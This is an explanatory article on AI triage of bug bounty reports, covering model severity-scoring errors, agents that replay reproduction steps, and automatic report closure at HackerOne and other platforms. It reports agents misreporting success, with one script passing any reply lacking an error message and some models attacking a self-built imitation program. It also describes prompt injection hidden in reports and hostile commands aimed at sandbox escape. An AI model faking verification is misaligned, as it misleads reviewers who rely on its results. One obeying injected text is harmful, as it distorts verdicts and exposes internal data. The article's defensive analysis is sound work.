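In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models more than 31,000 short descriptions from the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 79% of the individual ratings right, compared with 73% for the older GPT-4o. That still leaves many wrong scores. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight ratings right for only about 15% of the flaws. The real share is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the same descriptions.

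GPT-5 was weakest on availability, at 68%, and on privileges required, at 72%. The privileges rating depends on the same fact as Elastic's question about the realistic attacker, and the models often confused attacks that need no account with attacks that need an ordinary one. All six models got availability wrong for the same 29% of flaws, and combining their answers raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute many of the shared errors to descriptions that leave out necessary facts.

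### Where the inflated scores come from

*Narratives Mislead* traces the overrating to three misreadings. The researchers identified them by reading four reports closely and did not count how often each occurs across the benchmark.

Models can mistake a possible impact for one that was achieved. One researcher found a way to overwrite files on a server and mentioned that an attacker could use it to plant login keys or a remote-control script. The agreed confidentiality rating was None, because the flaw itself discloses no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated confidentiality High. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files would let an attacker run code, and that running code would expose data.

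FIRST's *User Guide* tells analysts to score only the impact they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. This counts only as a loss of confidentiality and scores 7.5, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to log in. If an ordinary user of the same computer obtains the password, the analyst can assume that this user will log in as the administrator, so all three impact ratings are High and the score is 7.8.

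**Models can mistake a large impact for crossing an authority boundary.** The scope rating changes only when a flaw in something under one security authority harms something under another. Cross-site scripting qualifies because the flaw is in a website and the harm occurs in the visitor's browser. In an example from the CVSS documents, an attacker uses a flaw in Microsoft Word to compromise all of a computer's system files. The damage is severe, but the scope is unchanged because the same authority governs Word and those files. All eight models answered that the scope had changed. A current frontier model answered correctly, though it may have remembered the published example. If a model made the same mistake with the invoice form because the flaw affects every customer, the score would rise from 6.5 to 7.7, which is rated High.

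**The models often treated missing facts as the worst case.** They flagged a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher score. Whether this is a mistake depends on the policy. Analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) do it deliberately. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, they assume the worst when a vendor withholds details and give 10.0 to a vulnerability published with no details at all. FIRST also tells analysts to assume a "reasonable worst-case" when they score a software library without knowing which programs use it. A bounty program that wants the model to leave unknown facts open has to put that in its instructions.

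### One flaw, five scores

Another Huntr report described an application that let users change their account's e-mail address without entering their password. The researchers gave it to Claude Opus 5.5, a recent frontier model, along with the CVSS specification and a tool for running calculations. The model reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account. It scored the flaw at 6.1, although the reporter had never claimed a takeover was possible.

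The researchers then had another copy of a model rewrite the report as a form with separate fields for the affected component, the attacker's position, the preconditions, the ability the attacker gains, and the effect the proof of concept demonstrated. The form also listed the missing facts and quoted the reporter's claims about further consequences in a field that did not count toward the score. With this version, Claude Opus 5.5 still mentioned a possible takeover but lowered its score to 4.2. The score had fallen to 2.4 with an earlier version, which stated outright that the reporter claimed no takeover.

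The two published scores are even further apart: Huntr's is 8.1, which includes the takeover, and the NVD's is 3.5. The form therefore moved the model's score closer to the NVD's and further from Huntr's. Which published score is right depends largely on whether an attacker who has changed the address can reset the password. Rewriting the report can't settle that, but someone with a test account could probably check it in minutes.

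The researchers tested the form on only four reports, which is enough to show that a current model can still make this kind of inference, but not how often it does. In the file-overwriting case, the form caused the opposite problem when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, counted only the harmless file that the proof of concept had created and scored the flaw at 4.0. Two of the other reports demonstrated only a ten-second delay or an empty file, although the security researcher had gained the ability to run commands. A triage system that counts only the demonstrated effects will underrate reports from security researchers who take care not to cause damage.

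### Why "no impact" needs evidence too

The benchmark in *Narratives Mislead* contains only one report with a severity of None, so the study doesn't show how often models reject valid reports, and we can only infer its relevance to rejection.

A triager can justify a high severity score with one plausible path to serious harm, but has to rule out every worse path to justify a low one. A finding of "no impact" requires ruling out all harm. To conclude that the invoice flaw is harmless, a triager has to know that everyone who can open the form is already allowed to see every invoice, or that the invoices contain nothing private. Reports seldom establish such facts, because the researcher is an outsider trying to show that harm is possible.

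The models in the study mostly assumed that missing details made a flaw more serious, but a system told to be skeptical may assume the opposite with no better evidence. AWS's tests showed that demanding proof can make models miss real flaws, and the e-mail flaw's score of 2.4 came from one added statement about what the reporter had not claimed.

HackerOne's definition of Not Applicable covers reports that demonstrate no security implications, so a report of a harmful flaw fits it if the finder explained the harm badly. A low severity rating can also have much the same effect as rejection. HackerOne's chief executive, Sprague, said in Help Net Security that programs now pay less, or nothing, for low-severity issues.

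Elastic considers the report's framing the largest source of wrong triage decisions, by both people and AI. The triage company's own instructions can bias a model too. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* tested one prompt that stressed that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms. With this prompt, the models detected on average 25 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable C and C++ samples than with a neutral one. They became less likely to label any code vulnerable, without getting better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. A company that tells its triage model that its queue is overflowing might get a similar result, although the study did not test bounty reports.

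### What newer models miss when they can read the code

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested exploitability separately from the other two questions. Each of its 75 cases paired a real software project with a publicly known vulnerability in an outside component the project used. The models had the project's full source code and web access, and had to decide only whether the vulnerability affected the project. Expert reviewers had concluded that it did in 22 cases. In most of the others, the project never ran the vulnerable part of the component.

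| Model | Accuracy | Affected projects found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 41% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.5 missed about six of the 22 affected projects and Claude Opus 4.6 missed fewer than three. This gap matters for triage because a company that chose by overall accuracy would pick GPT-5.5, even though it dismissed twice as many real problems. The figures are rough because so few projects were affected. The two cheaper models at the bottom of the table missed about half of the affected projects or more.

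Shi and colleagues note that even source code can't show how each organization has set up the software, so their experts judged exploitability under the documented or default settings.

### Business logic and access control

A business-logic flaw lets someone abuse a process whose individual steps all work as programmed. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100, and a clerk pays out $500 on one order as five refunds of $100. This is a flaw if the shop meant the limit to apply to the whole order rather than to each refund, but the code may contain only the number 100, with no indication of which the shop meant.

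Sprague considers business logic the hardest part of a researcher's work to automate, because code may not show why a refund needs approval or who should authorize a payment. In a HackerOne survey, 72% of researchers named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. Sprague calls this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive," because it shows where researchers find opportunities, not how well models perform.

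Access-control flaws, such as the one in the invoice form, raise the same difficulty. Hardly any company intends an attacker's text to run as a command on its server. But customers, their colleagues and the shop's accountants may all have good reasons to open an invoice, and the server responds the same way to each of them. To tell whether a report describes a flaw, a reader has to know who is supposed to have access.

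Access control remained the hardest category for Elastic's system, even after the company had compared it with thousands of past decisions. Elastic had to add a rule for Kibana, its dashboard software, to separate users who cross a boundary between roles from administrators who reach things they are already allowed to see. *Narratives Mislead* reports mixed results for access control. Models scored the severity of reports in a general access-control category more accurately than in any other common category, but missing authorization checks were among the hardest to score. These results don't contradict Elastic's experience, because most categories contained fewer than 20 reports and the study didn't measure validity.

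Reproducing a report can't settle every case of this kind. Testing the refund trick would show that the shop pays out $500 without a manager's approval, but only the shop's staff can say whether they meant to allow it.

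## Running the reproduction steps

Some triage systems test a report by having an AI agent follow the reproduction steps and record what happens. The agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and chooses each action based on the last result.

### HackerOne's exploit agent

HackerOne's agent runs its tests on the system named in the report. According to HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, the agent starts only after other checks have compared the report with the program's scope and rules and looked for duplicates. A valid report that wrongly fails one of those checks therefore never reaches the agent.

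The agent then checks four prerequisites:

1. It supports the type of flaw. The list includes cross-site scripting, injection, and exposed passwords or other sensitive data.
2. The system is in scope.
3. A web browser can reach the system.
4. The steps don't require logging in.

If any of these is missing, the agent returns the verdict "inconclusive" without trying the steps. Otherwise it opens the site in a sandboxed browser, follows the steps, and saves screenshots and logs. The verdict is "successful" if the agent reproduced the flaw and "unsuccessful" if it followed the steps but could not. The verdict is also "inconclusive" if the agent could not finish, for example because the site blocked automated browsers or the report lacked details. The company's staff can read a summary, look at the screenshots and follow the agent's reasoning in a log.

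The invoice report fails the fourth prerequisite. Testing it requires two logged-in accounts, and customer B must have bought something. The flaw might well count as a supported type, since invoices contain sensitive data, but the agent has no way to log in as customer A. If the shop had let anyone open an invoice without logging in, the agent could have tested the report.

The same prerequisite rules out every report about what one logged-in user can do to another, and most reports about business logic. The browser requirement rules out flaws in phone apps and in interfaces that only other programs use. Judging a report from its text also works worst for access control and business logic, so many of the reports that most need a test don't get one.

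HackerOne's co-founder Prins announced the agent in *When Security Teams Can Prove Exposure Risk, They Can Reduce It Faster* and promised broader coverage. Until then, reports outside its coverage go through the rest of the validation workflow without a live test. HackerOne doesn't say what share of reports meet all four prerequisites. It displays the live test's result as a pass or fail next to the other checks. An inconclusive result is neither a pass nor a fail, but a hurried reviewer could easily count it against the researcher.

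### Elastic's disposable machines

Elastic makes software that customers can install themselves, so it can test reports on its own copy. For each attempt, its system starts a new virtual machine, a simulated computer in a Google data center. The system chooses one of six templates, which install common combinations of Elastic's products, such as the search engine alone or with the Kibana dashboard. A script then runs the researcher's steps inside a container, an isolated environment on that machine, and Claude interprets the output. The script can run for up to five minutes, and the machine shuts itself down permanently after 30.

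An attempt costs between $0.80 and $4.90, mostly for the use of Claude. Reading a report costs $0.50 to $1.15.

A company that installs its own product can create as many user accounts as a test needs, so it could reproduce a flaw like the one in the invoice form. But Elastic has not yet automated tests that need a browser, the only kind HackerOne's agent runs.

About half of Elastic's attempts to reproduce a reported bug confirm the finding. In the other half, either the steps don't work, often because the researcher used an old version without the latest fixes, or the behavior is normal under the researcher's settings.

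Elastic gives two figures for how often it runs these tests, and they seem inconsistent. In its cost table, about 30% of reports go through reproduction. Elsewhere, it gives the figure as about 40% of the reports that pass the analysis stage, which would be only 12% of all reports, since the analysis rejects roughly 70%. Perhaps the cost table counts every report that passes the analysis, including those that the system accepts as theoretical or sends back with questions. Out of 100 reports, the tests would confirm about 15 using the first figure and 6 using the second.

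### Why the report is untrusted input

Anyone can submit a report, including someone who wants to attack the triage system. A language model reads the report alongside its own instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a report, for example to rate it as critical or to reveal internal information. Elastic considers this attack, called prompt injection, the most likely one because it requires no special access.

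Running the reproduction steps adds a further danger, because the system executes commands that a stranger wrote. The commands might be written to steal passwords, download malware, mine cryptocurrency or break out of the test environment into the company's network.

Elastic assumes that any single defense can fail, so it limits what a successful attacker could gain. The agent can't post to HackerOne or open a ticket for developers. It only saves its findings, and separate software copies them into an internal comment for a person to read. That software holds the HackerOne access key, which the agent never receives. Elastic also analyzes reports on one machine and runs the reproduction steps on another, which has no access to the full collection of past reports.

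The container that runs the steps has no internet connection, and any traffic leaving the host machine passes through a filter. Each test starts from the same clean template. Someone who broke out of the container would reach a nearly empty machine that would be discarded in less than half an hour.

These measures protect Elastic's systems, but they do less to keep its verdicts accurate. Text hidden in a report can still distort the analysis, and the second AI reviewer or a person then has to catch the error. The precautions can also make a test miss a real flaw. An attack that has to contact an outside server won't work in a container with no internet connection, and one that takes ten minutes to show an effect won't finish within the five-minute limit. Withholding logins leaves an attacker no account to steal, but it also prevents the agent from testing the invoice form.

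### How often agents reproduce known flaws

Researchers can measure how well agents reproduce flaws by giving them descriptions of known flaws. On one well-known benchmark, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the best systems now succeed most of the time. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws in 188 widely used programs, all of them memory-handling errors. The agent receives a short description of the flaw, the source code and a working copy of the program. It must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one.

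The best combinations of agent and model scored about 20% on CyberGym in mid-2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now report more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June and its general model GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. On a separate benchmark, ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*.

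Lack of skill is therefore becoming a less common reason for failure. But CyberGym gives an agent things a triager often lacks, including the source code and a ready-to-run program. A memory error also causes a crash that software can detect automatically, whereas the shop's server returns an ordinary page instead of crashing when it sends B's invoice to A.

Results for web software are lower. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 80 known flaws in web software. The agents had to install the software, find the flaw and exploit it. The best combination of agent and model reproduced 22.5% of the flaws within three attempts, though the models tested are now well over a year old.

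In another part of the study, the researchers supplied a working installation and the exact location of each flaw. The best combination then wrote scripts that ran without errors for 70% of the flaws, but the scripts triggered only 21%. An agent doing triage can therefore complete every step, see no error message and still miss a real flaw.

Logging in caused much of the difficulty. On 12 flaws that involved sending commands to a website's database, the best combination succeeded on 67% when the researchers gave it a login token, a code that proves the user has logged in. It succeeded on 50% when it had to log in by itself and 8% when it received no information about logging in.

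*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* covered far more software. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built a system in which some models install the software and attack it while others check their work. It reproduced 428 of 841 publicly known flaws (51%) at an average cost of $2.77. Its success rate was 73% for flaws in software libraries and 45% for those in web applications. It reproduced two of the nine flaws in the category that includes the invoice flaw.

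Almost half of the failures came from running out of time or money. In about two fifths of the attempts that ran out of money, the system got stuck installing the software and never had a fair chance to test the flaw. The system also had no browser and could not view images or videos, which some reports use as proof.

Newer systems prepare the test more carefully. The system in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets up the necessary accounts and data before it attempts an attack. For an access-control flaw, one user creates a record and a second user tries to open it, which is what the invoice report requires. On 200 flaws chosen to include many complicated cases, the system reproduced 59% of those in web software and 44% of the rest. Another recent system, described in *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026), produced working proofs for 10 of 25 flaws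 in real web applications.

The choice of flaws can affect the reproduction rate as much as the choice of system. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested one system on two collections and reproduced 83% of one and 54% of the other. None of these rates applies directly to bounty reports. Bounty reports usually include reproduction steps, unlike many of the public descriptions, which should make the agent's work easier. But a platform's agent often has neither the source code nor an account.

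Elastic's figure of one half is the share of reproduction attempts that succeeded. It doesn't show how many of the real flaws among those reports the system reproduced.

### Why a real flaw can fail to reproduce

Even a skilled agent can follow the steps for a real flaw and see nothing wrong, for several reasons:

- The agent tests the wrong version. Some of the models that Ullah and colleagues tried installed the latest release of a program instead of the affected one. Old versions can also be hard to run. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym with 920 flaws, notes that many old flaws belong to operating systems on which today's agents don't run without extra preparation.
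- An account or some data is missing. If B has never bought anything, there is no invoice for A to open.
- The timing is off. Some flaws appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, and an agent that waits for each reply before it sends the next request will miss them. *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), which describes an agent that reproduces bugs in a browser, warns that its checks may miss signs that depend on timing.
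- The configuration differs. The shop may have switched on the invoice form for business customers only, while the agent uses a private account.
- The report leaves out a step. The researcher may not realize that the form only works for someone who has just opened an invoice of their own. When a public proof of concept existed, Ullah and colleagues' system reproduced 15 of 20 flaws that exposed information. Without one, it reproduced 5 of 23.
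- The company has already fixed the flaw. If the shop repairs the form between the report and the test, an agent on the live site sees the same thing as if the flaw had never existed. A company that can install the version the researcher used can tell the two cases apart.

Chance also affects the result, because a model may act differently on each run. One of Ullah and colleagues' attempts failed because the agent had changed a system setting, and a fresh attempt at the same flaw succeeded. On a set of 60 flaws, repeated runs kept adding successes until about the seventh run.

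Sometimes the test itself is at fault. Among the remaining failures on CyberGym, depthfirst found cases where the description didn't match the fix or the agent had triggered a different bug.

### What a failed attempt proves

Elastic writes that reproduction turns an analyst's uncertain judgment into "a concrete yes-or-no answer." That fairly describes a successful reproduction, but a failed one leaves more doubt about whether the report is valid. The amount of doubt depends on the share of tested reports that are valid and the share of real flaws that the agent can reproduce.

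Suppose an agent tests 100 reports, half of them valid, and that it reproduces 70% of real flaws and never reports a success by mistake. These numbers are assumptions, because neither HackerOne nor Elastic gives the actual figures. The agent would confirm 35 of the 50 valid reports and fail to reproduce the other 15. It would also fail to reproduce the 50 invalid ones. Of its 65 failed attempts, 15, or 23%, would therefore involve real flaws.

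Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. If *v* is the share of tested reports that are valid and *r* is the share of real flaws that the agent reproduces, the share of failed attempts that concern real flaws is:

*v*(1 − *r*) / [*v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *v*)]

The table gives this share for several other assumptions, still without any false successes.

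| Real flaws the agent reproduces | If 25% of tested reports are valid | If 50% of tested reports are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 44% |
| 50% | 14% | 33% |
| 70% | 9% | 23% |
| 90% | 3% | 9% |

A failed attempt is useful evidence against a report when the agent is good at reproducing that kind of flaw, but it may be very weak evidence when the flaw is like the invoice one. Ullah and colleagues' system reproduced two of nine such flaws, or 22%. If a triage agent had the same rate, a failed attempt would lower the chance that the report is valid only from 50% to 44%. When an agent returns "inconclusive" because the report requires a login, it has tested nothing, so that verdict shouldn't change the chance at all.

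Elastic confirms about half of the reports it tests, more than the 35% implied by the example's assumptions. If its agent reproduces 70% of real flaws and makes no false confirmations, about 71 of every 100 tested reports are valid, and 21 of the 50 failures, or 43%, concern real flaws. If it reproduces 90%, that share falls to 11%. Elastic attributes its failures to old versions and expected behavior, which suggests that 11% is closer. To find out, Elastic would need to run the agent on reports already known to be valid.

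Trying again helps only with some causes of failure. In the original example, if a second attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, only about 8% of the reports that failed twice would be real. But an agent without a second account will fail the same way every time when the steps require one.

A company can be more systematic by writing automatic checks for the rules its software must never break, such as "no customer can read another customer's invoice." *MobileCybench* (2026) did this for mobile apps with checks it calls probes, which took about 30 hours of work per app. A company can run any new proof of concept against its probes to see which rules it breaks. An exploit that triggers no probe may still have broken a rule that nobody wrote a probe for.

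### How a success can mislead

An agent can also report success without having found a security flaw. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications and ran a proof of concept for each on a copy of the application they had installed. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that many were still false positives. Some described problems that didn't apply to the particular application.

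Letting the agent judge its own work can cause errors. Oke and colleagues print an example of a script their system wrote, which reports success for any reply that lacks one particular error message. Rather than rely on such reports, they use a separate program that hides random secrets in the target and confirms certain flaws only when the agent returns the right secret. For attacks that make the target connect to another computer, the program waits for that connection on a channel the agent cannot reach.

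A shop could use the same method by putting a random code word on B's test invoice. If the agent logs in as A and returns the code word, it has certainly read the invoice. HackerOne's agent gives its own verdict, although its screenshots let a person check that verdict.

The agent may also have attacked the wrong target. When some models in Ullah and colleagues' tests failed to install a program, they built a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. The researchers added other models to catch such mistakes. In a trial on 15 flaws that the full system could reproduce, removing those checkers cut correct reproductions to eight and led to more false ones. *ReproBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes flaws in internet routers, gives no credit for reproducing a flaw in a simulation.

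The agent may have triggered a different flaw from the one reported. This happened often enough in CyberGym that Wang and colleagues found 10 previously unknown flaws by accident. CyberGym detects such mismatches by running the same input on the repaired program, but a triager can't do that with a new report because no repair exists yet.

Even a faithful reproduction may show harmless behavior. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviors in 13 software projects built around AI agents. Only one met the study's criteria for a vulnerability, and one more was awaiting disclosure. Safeguards kept the other 20 from being vulnerabilities under the conditions tested.

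## From AI recommendation to automatic closure

An AI verdict affects a researcher only once somebody, or some program, acts on it. Suppose an AI system wrongly judges the invoice report to be Not Applicable. What happens next depends on how much authority the platform or company has given the system:

- If the AI only advises, an analyst sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and the report closes only if the analyst agrees.
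- If the AI closes reports and a person reviews them on objection, the report can close within minutes. It stays closed unless the researcher protests.
- If the AI closes reports and nobody routinely reviews them, the mistake lasts until someone at the company happens to look.

Elastic's system only makes recommendations. At Splunk, Nitu was confident enough after testing to let the system post its own verdict when it has enough evidence, though staff can still change the verdict. Nitu limits the system to three tickets per session, which makes unsupported details easier to catch. Nitu also tracks changed verdicts and reopened cases. A platform that receives tens of thousands of reports a month can't easily work at that pace.

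An AI that only makes recommendations can still come close to making the decisions. HackerOne's *Agentic Pentesting* advertises a 94% acceptance rate for Hai's recommendations. Reviewers may be checking carefully and finding few mistakes, or they may be accepting most recommendations with little checking. Either way, a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the AI starts to look like an unnecessary expense.

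### HackerOne's path to automatic closure

HackerOne used software to pick out weak reports before it had AI agents. HackerOne's *Human-Augmented Signal* describes an optional feature that flagged reports likely to be invalid. An analyst then checked whether the researcher met the program's Signal requirement, had selected a type of weakness, had used abusive language, or had described a known issue. Reports that the analyst dismissed were closed as Not Applicable and appeared in the program's inbox without a notification. A person made each decision, but none of these checks involved trying the reproduction steps, so reports could be rejected without verification even before AI triage.

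HackerOne (2025) launched Hai Triage on July 22, 2025. AI identified out-of-scope and duplicate reports, and analysts reviewed "the remaining reports." HackerOne didn't say whether a person checked the reports the AI set aside.

By February 2026, HackerOne had added an AI agent that assessed whether a reported flaw existed, looked for duplicates and made a recommendation, according to Security Boulevard's *HackerOne Adds AI Agent to Validate Vulnerabilities* (2026). HackerOne said that early users had cut their validation time by 56%.

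The surge in reports began that month. In May, Lee wrote that agents were freeing HackerOne's staff for "the judgment calls that only humans can make." Between July and September, the company increased automatic closures of reports that its agents classified as clear cases of Spam, Duplicate, Informative or Not Applicable. Lee says that HackerOne introduced these closures gradually, and only after the agents had proved more accurate than its baseline.

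Some of these four verdicts are harder to reach from a report's text than others. Spam is usually obvious, and an agent can compare a suspected duplicate with the earlier report. But whether the invoice report is Not Applicable depends on how the shop's server responds. Lee doesn't say whether an agent has to test a claim before closing a report as Not Applicable. HackerOne's exploit agent can't test any report that requires a login.

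### How many reports the agents handle

By November, agents were processing close to half of HackerOne's volume, according to Lee. At March's level of about 47,000 submissions, that would be roughly 23,000 reports a month. Some of those may not have been closed, because the agents can also ask for more details or send a report to the validation team. HackerOne advertises a higher, undated figure of 64% of reports "handled before human touch," which may include such cases too.

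If that half consisted entirely of closures, AI would now be closing most of the reports that HackerOne doesn't accept. In March, a quarter of all reports were valid, so half of the total would be two thirds of the reports not accepted. If the valid share has fallen to 17%, it would be three fifths. Lee doesn't break the figure down, so Not Applicable closures could be a large or small part of it.

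### HackerOne's conflicting descriptions

HackerOne has published conflicting accounts of whether its AI can close a report. Its guide to Hai Triage describes a system called Agentic Validation that can close reports by itself under any of the four verdicts. According to its documentation for Agentic Signal Enrichment, that tool takes no action on its own, including closing duplicates, and leaves a person to review and apply every recommendation.

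Signal Enrichment and Agentic Validation may be separate products. HackerOne offers Signal Enrichment to Hai Triage customers and to companies on its Platform plan, and shows them the results on the report page. In the guide, Agentic Validation is part of HackerOne's own triage service. Lee also mentions Signal Enrichment separately from the agents that close reports.

But they may be one product that HackerOne has renamed. Both classify the flaw, identify the affected system, estimate severity and suggest a closing state, and the web address of the Signal Enrichment documentation still contains the words "agentic validation." If they are the same product, at least one description is out of date. The Hai Triage guide looks partly revised, because HackerOne writes there that the agent doesn't communicate with researchers beyond an automated first response, but further down that it can ask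 them for more information.

It's also possible that one component makes the recommendations and another acts on them. Signal Enrichment would then never close a report itself, but its recommendation could still lead to a report being closed without anyone's approval, contrary to what HackerOne tells customers.

HackerOne's public documents don't settle which of these is right, but Lee's November statement establishes that some reports are closed before a person reviews them. A Hai Triage customer who has read only about Signal Enrichment would expect a person to review every report before it is closed.

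The guide also states that the agent doesn't override an analyst's judgment of validity. That doesn't rule out automatic closure, because an agent that closes a report minutes after it arrives does so before any analyst has judged whether it is valid.

HackerOne's broader promises of human control have a similar gap. An earlier article about Hai, HackerOne's *Agentic AI*, promised that every action requires approval. *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) promises human oversight by default for "sensitive actions" and gives paying bounties and changing a program's scope as examples, but doesn't mention closing reports. HackerOne thus explicitly requires a person's involvement before it pays for a report, but has no matching rule for dismissing one. The article also says that the company logs every agent decision and its reasoning, so an auditor should be able to find out later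 why a report was closed.

### What researchers are told

Researchers can sometimes tell that an AI system handled their report, because automated messages come from an account called hackerone-agent, which HackerOne labels as a bot. But researchers never see the system's internal recommendation, which the customer can read along with the reasoning.

When a person closes a report on the AI's advice, the AI may also have drafted the closing comment. HackerOne doesn't say whether such comments are labeled. A researcher who receives one under an analyst's name can't tell whether the analyst tested the flaw, only read the report, or approved the draft without doing either. The researcher's next step depends on which of these happened. If nobody has sent the invoice request, the best reply is to ask someone to send it. If an analyst sent it and got an error, the researcher needs to find out how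 the analyst's test differed from their own.

### Practice at other platforms

Several of HackerOne's competitors say that a person still checks every report.

Intigriti's *AI Model Card* (2026) reports that its model for estimating whether a report is valid was right 79% of the time. The model considers features such as the report's structure, type, severity and submission history. Most of its mistakes are Informative reports that it classifies as valid, because their content rather than their form makes them Informative. A separate agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, supports triage decisions. *How Triage Assist is raising the bar in crowdsourced security* (Bogaerts, 2026) explains that human triagers verify all submissions, partly to reduce the risk of closing one in error. However, *Common AI misconceptions debugged!* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the AI suggesting "this looks invalid"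 before a triager decides.

Bugcrowd uses one model to predict duplicates and another to find critical flaws. In an undated post, the company says its triage team reviews every automated submission by hand. It responded to the flood of AI-generated reports by announcing account restrictions. Bugcrowd reviews any account that submits ten invalid reports in a row, and valid reports rejected by mistake presumably count toward the ten. It may then suspend the account for 30 days if the researcher submitted AI output without checking it properly.

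At YesWeHack, a European platform, AI fills in missing details, scores likely duplicates and gives a first indication of severity. Human experts then reproduce the flaw, according to YesWeHack's *Scaling Bug Bounty triage in the AI era* (2026). The checks for duplicates and program rules come before reproduction, so a report that fails them may never be tested. YesWeHack also advertises "zero false positives," but this describes the reports that reach customers, and a platform could achieve the same result by rejecting every doubtful report.

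HackenProof, which handles many cryptocurrency programs, lets customers of its *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services* choose manual triage, AI triage by a system called hBrain, or a hybrid of the two. It promises that "No decision ships without review" only for the hybrid. Under the AI option, hBrain filters out spam, duplicates and out-of-scope reports and prepares the rest for review. HackenProof also says that its analysts reproduce every reported issue, but it says this about the service in general, so it's unclear whether a person routinely reviews the reports that hBrain filters out under the AI option.

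Customers can also add their own automation. HackenProof has built software that connects an assistant such as Claude to a company's bounty dashboard. According to HackenProof's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage*, the assistant can open a report, compare it with the scope rules, search for duplicates and draft a decision with a reply to the researcher. A program could therefore have two AI opinions on a report, one from the platform and one from its own staff's assistant, before anyone tests the flaw.

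### Reports that never reach the second filter

"We aren't comfortable with an AI system autonomously closing or triaging bug bounty reports," Elastic writes, and it has a person make the final decision on every report. But its system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has marked for validation. Elastic uses that AI as a first filter to avoid paying to repeat work that it thinks HackerOne already does well. Elastic's promise of a human decision therefore covers only the reports that pass an AI system it doesn't control.

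Elastic doesn't say who checks the rest. Some may go to HackerOne's human intake analysts, who can forward them for validation, and others may close automatically. Elastic's staff could review those too, since programs can reopen any closed report and, according to HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, all submissions remain visible in a program's inbox. That helps only if someone has time to review reports that the company is paying HackerOne to filter out.

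A small error at the first filter can matter more than a large one at the second. Suppose researchers submit 100 valid reports about Elastic's products and HackerOne's AI wrongly stops five of them, a number chosen only for illustration. Elastic's system then assesses the other 95. If it recommends rejecting a quarter of them, as it probably did with the valid reports in Elastic's tuning sample, about 24 valid reports reach an engineer with that recommendation. The engineer can still accept all 24, but never sees the five that HackerOne's AI stopped.

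Elastic's accuracy tests can't reveal such losses either, because they don't measure what HackerOne's AI removes from the live queue.

Both companies also rely on models from Anthropic, although HackerOne may use others as well. An opinion piece, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, warns that organizations that depend on the same few models share their blind spots. It recommends reviewing work with a different model, a different method or a person. This is sensible advice for catching worthless reports that the first filter lets through, but a different second model can recover valid reports that the filter rejects only if it receives them too.

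### When past verdicts decide new ones

To keep recommendations consistent, HackerOne's Signal Enrichment looks up how a program handled similar past reports, which the company calls precedence analysis. It uses only that customer's history. HackerOne also advertises that Hai uses "patterns from past findings" to help filter out findings that can't be reproduced, though it says that its analysts reproduce findings too.

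An earlier verdict is a good precedent when it applied a rule. If the shop excludes its supplier's website from the program, every report about that website should get the same answer.

Closing reports by precedent works badly when the earlier verdict was a guess. Suppose a researcher reports the invoice form, and an AI system closes the report as Not Applicable on the assumption that the server checks who owns each invoice. The researcher is busy and doesn't object. A month later, a second researcher reports the same form, and the system finds the earlier, very similar report and closes the new one too. By the time a third researcher reports the form, the system can cite two matching precedents, which look like settled policy even though nobody has sent a request to test whether the server checks ownership.

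The second report should have made the flaw more believable because two people had found it, though how much more depends on how they found it. Lee notes that several researchers often run AI scanning tools on the same open-source code, and two reports from similar tools may repeat the same mistake. Even then, the second report is not evidence against the flaw, but a system that follows precedent can treat it as another reason to reject.

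Acceptance rates can mislead in the same way. If 10% of the reports in a category are valid and triage wrongly rejects 30% of those, the program's records will show an acceptance rate of 7%. A system that requires more evidence in categories with low rates, as Elastic's does, will then be stricter than it should be. If its own rejections count toward the next rate, that rate can fall further. Elastic doesn't yet feed outcomes back into its rules automatically, so the system can't drift by itself, but its engineers could still carry the error over if they recalculate the rates from the same records.

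How long a mistake lasts depends on how the system uses past verdicts. Intigriti retrains its in-house models every six months on updated decisions, including its triagers' verdicts on reports the AI had already assessed. A wrong label can influence the model until the next retraining or longer. HackerOne says it doesn't train language models on confidential customer or researcher data. If its agents use past verdicts only by looking them up, correcting a wrong verdict should immediately stop it from affecting new reports.

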